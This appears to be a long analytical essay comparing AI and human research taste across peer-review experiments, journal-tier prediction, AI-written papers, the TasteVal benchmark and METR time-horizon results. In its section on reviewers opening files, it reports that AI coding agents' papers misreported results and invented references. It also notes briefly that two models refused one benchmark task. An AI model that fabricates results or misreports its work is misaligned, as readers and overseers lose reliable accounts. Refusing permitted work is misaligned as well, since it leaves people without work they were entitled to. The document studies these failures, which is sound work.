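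AI ideas are repetitive, and this weakness appears even without matching them to human work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) sorts ideas by the kind of opportunity they pursue and their style of research, and finds that AI ideas cover a narrower range than human ones. In *IdeaTaste*, 300 proposals on automated research from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13 out of 100 for diversity, against 88 for the human papers. Giving each agent its own topic raised the score to 62. Much of the repetition therefore came from sending the same request to the same model 300 times, and a single researcher asked for 300 ideas would also repeat herself.

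The human level is a hard standard for anyone to meet. Scientists who published in August 2026 could read and react to that spring's papers, and several papers may come from one team. The agents had nothing later than December 2025. Zhong and colleagues describe the human level as a reference line for where research went, not as the score of a competitor working under the same conditions. A human baseline would require researchers to write proposals from the same frozen literature, and their proposals would probably also match the next year's papers less often than those papers match one another.

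## What does acceptance by a journal or conference show?

Editors and reviewers read a paper and decide within months whether to accept it, while citations take years to build up. Gong and colleagues prefer these decisions to citations as a record of taste, because choosing what a journal should publish is an act of judgment. Researchers can use acceptance to test an AI system as a judge, by asking it to predict which papers were accepted, or as an author, by submitting papers it wrote. Both tests depend on how well editors and reviewers judge papers.

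### Two committees, one paper

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back on an experiment they ran in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS. They split the reviewers into two committees and had both decide separately on the same random sample of about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that any paper had a second committee.

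| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. If those in 2021 had drawn lots at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent of papers. A paper accepted by one committee had a 49 percent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15 percent for a rejected or withdrawn paper. If the other committee considered one paper of each kind and accepted only one, there would be about an 85 percent chance that it chose the paper the first committee had accepted.

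Many of the split decisions were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers who had handled these papers what had happened, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48 percent of their answers. But the committees also disagreed about which work was outstanding. One committee chose 29 of the 882 papers for talks or other special recognition, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

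These results imply a noise ceiling for any test that uses acceptance as its answer key. If each committee's verdict combines a quality that both committees can see with errors of its own, and quality and errors both follow bell curves, the 2021 figures imply that about 62 percent of accepted papers belonged among the best 23 percent of submissions. Under the same assumptions, a perfect judge who accepted as many papers as the committees did would match one committee on about 83 percent of decisions, compared with 77 percent for a judge who rejected everything.

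Conferences other than NeurIPS probably have this problem too. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025. It simulates two committees and finds that they disagree about as often as in the 2021 experiment.

### What the review scores predicted

More consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists. So they also checked whether the 2014 review scores predicted how many citations each paper had seven years later.

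The correlation for the 414 accepted papers was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

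Part of that contrast is statistical, because accepted papers nearly all have similarly high scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions would fall to about 0.15 among the top quarter by score. That value is at the edge of the margin of error around the observed 0.05, so the reviewers may have had some ability to rank good papers, but this comparison was too weak to detect it.

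Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted an accepted paper's citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, since it makes reviewers more confident and papers easier to use. If so, an AI system that writes clearly has an advantage in both peer review and citations that is unrelated to its choice of problem.

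### Predicting the reviewers' decision

An AI system can already predict acceptance about as well as a second committee can. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer that writes five reviews of a finished paper and then decides whether to accept it. It scored 66 percent on ICLR papers that came out after the model's training data ended, by the *SoundnessBench* measure, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 also scored 66 percent when Yamada and colleagues compared them with each other. The perfect judge described above would score about 75 percent.

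The automated reviewer and the human committees made different errors, though. The automated reviewer accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the committees accepted only 17 percent of each other's rejections. It offset this by rejecting far fewer of the accepted papers than the committees did.

These judges read complete papers. The journal-tier test by Gong and colleagues comes closer to testing problem choice, because its judges saw no results. Gong and colleagues took 120 management articles published after June 2025 and reduced each to a short pitch that gave the research question and its theoretical framing but left out the methods, findings, authors and journal. The articles came from 19 journals that management scholars had sorted into four tiers of prestige, with 30 articles from each tier.

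| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25.0% |
| 11 general AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 48 editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four models trained on publication records | 55.0–59.2% |

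The majority votes leave out ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches for the editors. They also make the general models look further behind than they are, since a vote pools several people's opinions. Compared with a single editor, the average general model was about 5 points behind, and the best was slightly ahead.

Each of the four trained models learned from 4,479 earlier pitches labeled with their journals' tiers. Gong and colleagues repeated the training in seven other social sciences, and the best model in economics placed 69.5 percent of 200 pitches correctly. Across all eight fields, the best results ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. Two leading general models averaged 31 and 34 percent. No economists or psychologists took the test, so the models can be compared with people only in management.

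### Does the trained model have taste?

A model can beat editors at this task without being a better judge of ideas. If one third-tier journal published most of the field's work on family firms, a model given enough examples would put every pitch about family firms in the third tier and usually be right, without assessing the quality of the research question. An editor who did assess it would often choose a different tier and be marked wrong.

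Gong and colleagues reply that models without the special training scored near chance, although they had probably read about journal rankings. This shows that general knowledge of the rankings isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a link between topics and tiers that a model can learn only from thousands of labeled examples.

The editors also had a harder task than they do at work, where they normally see a paper's methods and findings, which influence where it is published. They also differed about where one tier stops and the next begins. On scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.05 on the exact tier but 0.31 when near misses counted as partial agreement. They shared a rough sense of which ideas were better, but scoring only exact tier matches captures little of it.

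Still, the trained models seem to have learned something beyond the habits of particular journals. A version of GPT-4.1 trained only on management papers placed 37.9 percent of pitches correctly in the other seven fields, which have different journals and mostly different topics. This isn't much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 34.3 percent across all eight fields without such training. In management, the same GPT-4.1 model scored 55.0 percent on the full text and 49.2 percent after Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to short statements. So it wasn't relying only on phrasing, but it may still have relied on the topic, which even a short statement reveals.

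The general models gave better evidence of judgment when Gong and colleagues showed them two pitches at a time and asked which was better. The trained GPT-4.1 was right on 84.3 percent of 300 pairs, and three general models, which had never trained on the tier labels, were right on 74 to 79 percent. These three models' lead over chance was 70 to 84 percent as large as the trained model's, whereas the general models' average lead on the four-tier test had been only a fifth as large.

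The general models had done badly on the tiers partly because they were lenient. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of pitches in one tier. Leniency doesn't lower a judge's score when the judge only has to say which of two ideas is better. Most of the general models' apparent deficit therefore came from the form of the question, although some of the articles may have been in their training data. The editors rated pitches only by tier, so nobody knows how the editors would have done on the pairs.

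### Papers written by AI

To get a paper accepted, an AI system has to produce research as well as judge it. The AI Scientist is a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes up the results. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' permission. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all and accepted about 70 percent. Its reviewers knew some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

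One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Yamada and colleagues then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low. One success in three is weak evidence of the system's usual standard. If each paper had only a 20 percent chance of acceptance, at least one would get in almost half the time. If each had the workshop's average chance of 70 percent, at most one would get in about a fifth of the time.

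People also made some of the choices. The system received the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. The team then kept the most promising outputs at each stage and selected the final three for their fit with the theme, working code and correct formatting. Nobody edited the papers. Yamada and colleagues say that without this filtering the same three papers would still have existed, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find them, and picking out promising projects is part of research taste. The team's own reviewers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

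Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted to the main program of ACL (2025) later that year. Its developer, Intology, called it the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a top-tier conference, in an announcement quoted in *zochi publishes a paper*. ACL accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions to its main program, or about 20 percent, which is a much harder test than the workshop. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers.

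Kirgis and colleagues also warn that developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. According to Scientific American, The AI Scientist can write a passable paper in 15 hours for about $140, so a developer could write 20 for less than $3,000. If each had a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the developer would have a 64 percent chance of at least one acceptance. An acceptance is hard to interpret unless the developer says how many papers it submitted.

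Rejections and absences can mislead too. The senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026 told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written papers, so their absence there won't be evidence that AI systems can't write them.

Few of these tests let the AI choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent received only a one- or two-sentence description of a research area and formed its own question. AI reviewers judged the resulting papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. The low ratings are consistent with AI lagging in its choice of problems. However, nobody had checked these reviewers' ratings against human decisions, and no human-written papers went through the same process.

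### When reviewers can open the files

Reviewers of a manuscript usually have to take its numbers on trust. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that an AI reviewer with only the text could not detect fabricated experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters by having three AI agents each write three computer science papers on each of 13 topics, for a total of 117. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (with K2.5).

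An automated reviewer first scored each paper from the manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed them all with access to the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues themselves checked each paper against its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that misreport their results or methods | 31% | 5% | 77% |
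| Papers with invented or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged on its manuscripts alone, Claude Code looked like a typical human researcher. The same automated reviewer gave an average score of 5.59 to papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to papers it rejected. That gap is only a quarter of a point, while the conference's human reviewers separated the same two groups by a point and a half. The automated scores barely distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, so they can't establish that an AI paper belongs with either group. After looking at the files, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

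Fabrication explains only part of the drop in scores. Codex rarely misreported anything and still lost 0.42 points, about half as much as the other two. Some of the drop probably came from the change of reviewers, who may have been stricter, and some from weak experiments that the files made easier to see.

Human papers did not go through the second review, where they might also have lost points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals, and several remarked that the AI reviewers had examined the code more thoroughly. Human authors, then, seldom face this kind of inspection. Comparing inspected AI papers with uninspected human papers will overstate the gap.

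It's also unclear how much of the failure was due to poor taste. Inventing a result is dishonest reporting, and leaving out a planned comparison is poor execution. Running one small test where the question needs several is closer to poor experimental taste, though an agent short of time might do the same. Zhang and colleagues tested whether computing power was the limit by giving Codex eight faster processors for the topics that needed them most. Its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and they blamed the way it designed experiments. An acceptance decision reflects all these faults together, so a low acceptance rate for AI papers can't by itself show that poor taste is the cause.

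At least some of the faults can be fixed. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a Google system that attempted 107 problems from recent papers at leading conferences and beat the best published human result on 86. An audit reproduced the reported scores by rerunning the code, found that the written methods matched the programs, and found no invented references among 1,814. The automated reviewer that Zhang and colleagues used gave the system's papers an average of 5.7, above its average for papers accepted at ICLR 2026. That reviewer is poor at separating good papers from bad, so the audit and the 86 improved results are much better evidence than the rating. They show strong execution and some experimental taste, but people had chosen the problems, and each came with a published score to beat.

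## How do AI systems compare when experimental judgment is scored by results?

To score experimental taste by results, testers have to keep coding skill out of the score, because a poor result can come from a bad idea or from a bug in the code used to test it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had the person or model under test make all the research decisions and used the same AI coder to carry them out for everyone.

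### How the test works

The Researcher, the person or model being tested, receives a machine-learning problem, training data, and a separate validation set for checking progress. It can read papers and search the web, but it can't write or run experiment code. It describes each experiment in words, and the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the measurements. Jaffe and Sherburn don't tell the Coder whether a person or a model wrote the description. A language model checks every description and sends back any that leave research decisions to the Coder or dictate the code. Another checks the Coder's reports and sends back any that interpret the results or suggest what to try next.

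Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful chip used to train AI models, and the Researcher runs one experiment at a time. Thinking time doesn't count toward the 40 hours, though the whole attempt must end within 120 hours. When an experiment produces a solution, the Researcher sees its score on the validation set. The result of the attempt is one solution's score on test data that the Researcher never sees. The Researcher usually picks that solution.

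The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a ninth that they did not use. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would require repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher must decide whether to repeat it that much or give Zulu a smaller share, how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which of these questions to test first.

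The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same Coder and limits as the models, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each model's score is its average over six attempts per task, while the human baseline is the best expert attempt on each task.

Having to work through the Coder may have put the experts at a disadvantage. The checker rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions in the best human attempts, mostly for vagueness, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. But rejections used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system.

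### Measuring taste in hours

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time two Researchers need to reach the same score. Suppose the best expert on a task reaches a certain score at the end of the 40 hours, and a model reaches it after 20. The model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, which means that its better choices of experiment save as much time as a chip that runs twice as fast. If the model instead ends its 40 hours with a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The comparison always uses the lower of the two final scores, since both reached it.

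A second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores how long the work took. It puts the final score on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's result. These are the figures for the human baseline and nine of the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
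| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Best human attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
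| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, took 40 hours to reach a score that the best experts would have matched in about three. Opus 5.5 does in about 17 hours what takes the best experts 40. Each of its attempts costs an average of $282, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. On this test, at least, the best AI system does not lag behind the best experts in experimental taste.

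The size of its lead is much less certain. A model's multipliers often differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which eight tasks are in the test. A model that was ten times as fast as the experts on four tasks and ten times as slow on the other four would score 1, the same as a model that matched the experts on every task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven changed their multipliers very little.

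The 2.30 is also partly an indirect estimate. Once a model has passed the best human score, comparing it with the experts shows how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0, then converted the results into human units using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion rate varied up to ninefold between tasks, but comparing every model directly with the experts made little difference to the estimated speed of progress.

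Dividing the work between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error.

### One set of attempts, two speeds

The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that it sped up. Recent progress therefore looks about five times faster by the compute multiplier than by the performance multiplier, although both are based on the same attempts.

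Most of that contrast remains when the periods match, though comparing different periods could account for some of it. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, about three doublings, while the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, about 0.7 of a doubling.

The two speeds differ because research usually has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gets 90 percent of the way to the final score in the first 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to gain the last 10 percent. A model that finishes at 90 percent has a performance multiplier of 0.9 but a compute multiplier of only 0.25. If the next model matches the expert's final score, its performance multiplier rises by a ninth, while its compute multiplier quadruples.

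Neither measure gives the true speed at which taste is improving. The compute multiplier is more useful to a company that is short of computing power, because it shows how much time better decisions save. The final score matters more to someone who has 40 hours and wants the best possible solution, and on that measure Opus 5.5 leads the best experts by 14 percent. The final score can also make progress look slow, because most of the tasks have a theoretical limit on how good a solution can be.

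Models are also improving slowly on a third measure of progress, predicting how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed in *TasteVal* and asked several models to predict each one's validation score. The models could see the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so an error of 1 equals a typical change. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Because scores vary by chance between identical experiments, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between these figures, and on the current trend they will have closed 90 percent of it in late 2030. The test has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether models predict better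 or worse than experts.

### A second comparison with experts

A study of AI safety problems also found AI ahead of human researchers on measured results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents, built on Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, but the best AI methods did better than theirs.

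This is weaker evidence about taste than *TasteVal*. The agents wrote their own code, so their advantage may have come partly from execution. The comparison also uses the best AI methods, and the best of many attempts will look better than a typical one. But in a check that bears more directly on judgment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point, and the agents did no better than without them. If the human ideas had been much better than the agents' own, they should have helped. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used during development, so the agents had not merely learned to exploit the scoring.

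These results look very different from those of *TASTE*, in which leading models barely beat guessing when they tried to predict experts' preferences between research proposals. The use of ratings in *TASTE* and results in *TasteVal* doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two tests also measure different skills. In *TASTE*, models judge a whole project before any work has been done, whereas in *TasteVal* the problem is fixed and the Researcher can learn from dozens of experiments along the way.

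### What happens when the score is hidden

In *TasteVal*, testers use the score to see who did better, and the Researcher uses it after each experiment to see whether the last idea helped. A Researcher with poor judgment could make some progress by trying things and keeping whatever raised the score. Most research has no such score, so people have to build their own measures of progress, which are often flawed.

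Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation set, no scores and no access to the scoring program. The instructions mentioned a hidden score but not how the testers would calculate it. Two models made six attempts at each task:

| Compute multiplier on the same four tasks | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) |
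| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) |

Opus 5.0 kept 49 percent of its multiplier and Opus 4.5 kept 40 percent. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The data for Opus 5.0 are compatible with any loss from zero to four-fifths of its multiplier.

The best guess is still that hiding the score roughly halves the multiplier. Such a drop would mean that the models make less progress when they can't check their work. It would not be measurability bias, because the testers scored both versions the same way and changed only the Researcher's feedback.

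The experiment doesn't show that AI systems fall behind people when the score is hidden, because no expert attempted that version. The 0.54 multiplier compares a model that couldn't see its score with experts who could. If the experts had also lost half their efficiency, Opus 5.0 would have been about level with them. If they had lost only a quarter, its multiplier would have been about 0.72. Experts would probably have lost some efficiency, so 0.54 is best read as a lower limit.

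The gap between the two models was about the same size in both versions, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden. If the multiplier also doubles every three months with the score hidden, halving it sets a model back by only about three months. But that estimate rests on two models, and these tasks were still easier to check than much of real research. A correct score existed, even though the Researcher couldn't see it, and a good guess about what it measured would help a lot.

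The newer model, Opus 5.0, also seems to have guessed better what the real test would be. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data were often a poor guide to its real score. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the testers would use. Deciding how to measure progress is part of experimental taste, but the ordinary version of *TasteVal* hardly tests it because the testers have already chosen the measure.

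### Reading the results

A system can get a good final score without understanding every experiment correctly. Training the same model twice from different random starting points usually gives slightly different scores. If those scores typically differ by half a point, a change that appears to gain 0.3 points may have done nothing, and finding out requires running the experiment again.

In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the human experts with the strongest attempts began by measuring how much repeated runs differed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The models mostly didn't do this, and Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Partly for this reason, it seldom gave up on an idea halfway through, canceling an average of 0.6 experiments,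 compared with 5.4 in the best human attempts.

This looks like a real weakness in interpreting results, and scoring by results may understate it. In *TasteVal*, a Researcher who mistakes luck for progress loses little if the next experiment goes well. In a published paper, the same mistake becomes a false finding that other people build on. But every repeated experiment takes hours that could go to a new idea, and Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72 without repeats. Careful checking may be worth less in a 40-hour contest than in science generally.

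Some of these habits depend on how testers run the model. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to write 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other text before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment, and read more widely. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no gain.

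### Combining known methods

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model, Claude Fable 5.0, check 540 solutions for novelty, 30 from each of 18 models, and it found no inventions. It sorted the solutions into four classes. A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings. A "composed" one combines known parts in a way that nobody had published. A "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one has a part that doesn't exist in the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts contained no inventions either.

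Attempts with better results tended to use more ambitious solutions, but only up to a point. Most solutions were tuned in attempts with a multiplier below 0.5, and most were composed in attempts above that. For every model released before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 solutions was modified.

Of the experts' solutions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed, 8 percent modified and none invented. With only about two dozen human attempts, 8 percent is about two solutions, too few to show that experts modify methods more often than current models do. The absence of human inventions is also weak evidence, because if experts invented something in one attempt out of 20, there would still be a 29 percent chance of finding no inventions in 24 attempts. The absence of inventions in the models' 540 solutions is much stronger evidence. If the models produced an invention that the labeling model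 could recognize in even one solution out of 100, the chance of finding none in 540 would be below 1 percent.

So the models rarely or never invent new methods under these conditions, and we don't know how often experts do. The conditions discourage invention, because a new method often fails at first, and someone with 40 hours on one chip can usually gain more by combining methods that already work.

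*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can invent a training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper they have never seen. In the first version, the agents had to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of that gain.

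This result counts against the expectation that AI will soon invent its own training methods, but it doesn't establish that AI lags behind typical researchers. The target is a published success, and most researchers who tried to match a particular success within a fixed budget would fail too. The results also cover only one technique, and Owen and Bye call them early. Testing a group of experts on the same target with the same budget would provide the missing human baseline.

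### Is this taste?

One objection to *TasteVal* is that it measures skill at improving a number, which is different from taste. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) links to *TasteVal* while discussing "number-go-up tasks," problems whose results are numerical and easy to verify. The post calls for more such tests in AI safety, but points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and why. Some problems are also hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

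Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. Their definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, which they say *TasteVal* doesn't test. They also describe the models' progress as "shallow and moderate optimization," meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods.

The test still depends partly on experimental taste. Every Researcher had the same Coder, the same 40 hours and the same feedback, yet Opus 5.5's multiplier was about 30 times o1's. The models differed in which experiments they chose and what they learned from the results, which is how this field usually defines experimental taste. Older models such as o1 often did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution, even though they could see the score.

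The objection is right that under a fixed score, researchers get no credit for understanding why a method works unless that understanding raises the score. They also get no credit for pointing out that the score measures the wrong thing, although in real research that might be a very valuable finding.

In *TasteVal*, the testers choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, so the model directs only the experiments. Hall and Myers therefore overstate the results when they write that such work shows AI's "ability to self-direct research" doubling every three months. In their own test, SnyderBench, recent models usually beat a leading political scientist on study design but mostly lost on the choice of question, which *TasteVal* leaves to the testers.

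Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures model, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers. This raised from 51 to 88 percent the estimated chance that improvements in taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating, and it moved the median date for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the calculation depends on problem choice improving as fast as the skills *TasteVal* measures. If it improves more slowly, the forecast date is too early. The calculation also depends on the same rate of improvement holding for research at leading AI companies, which uses far more computing power and has less reliable feedback.

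## Is there a real lag on work that is long and hard to check?

*TasteVal* gives each Researcher 40 hours of computing time and a problem that someone else has chosen. Much real research takes longer and has no score. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update that addresses both differences, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR tested public models on longer tasks than it had used before, and on tasks where only a person can decide whether the work is good.

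### METR's update

Under METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, a model rated at 12 hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 in all. Soon afterward, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated.

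The new set has tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

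The speed of growth is more certain than the horizon itself. METR estimated, rather than measured, most of the human completion times for the new tasks, and even measured times are noisy. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this noise in the older set might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the older data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours.

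The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and the models would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

To test judgment, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs. It also had models rate philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. The rating task was probably LMCA, Cooper and colleagues' collection of rated critiques, because METR (2026) had used LMCA as one of five tasks when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

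Press accounts of the design task report two judgments that seem to conflict. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and according to Faisal, none was good enough for METR to use. Yet both accounts quote METR as placing Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." Both judgments can be true if the bar is set lower than usefulness. For example, a design might be competent but repeat a test METR already has.

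Neither account gives the number of designs METR's staff read, so "none" is hard to interpret. If one AI design in ten were useful, a set of five would contain no useful designs 59 percent of the time, but a set of 30 would contain none only 4 percent of the time. The accounts also don't give a score for people who attempted the same task, and professional evaluators discard many of their own ideas. The result is good evidence that METR can't yet hand this work to a model, but much weaker evidence that models are further behind people in designing evaluations than in coding.

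METR is also cautious, because it had too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

### Is the difficulty length or checking?

A long task can be easy to check, and a short one can be hard to check. A formal proof may take a team months to write, but a computer can verify it in minutes. Someone can rate a critique in a few minutes, yet there is no answer key for the rating. When models fail at a long, open-ended project, the cause could be either its length or the difficulty of checking the work.

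Within METR's software tasks, models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so length matters even when a computer checks the work. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take them two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

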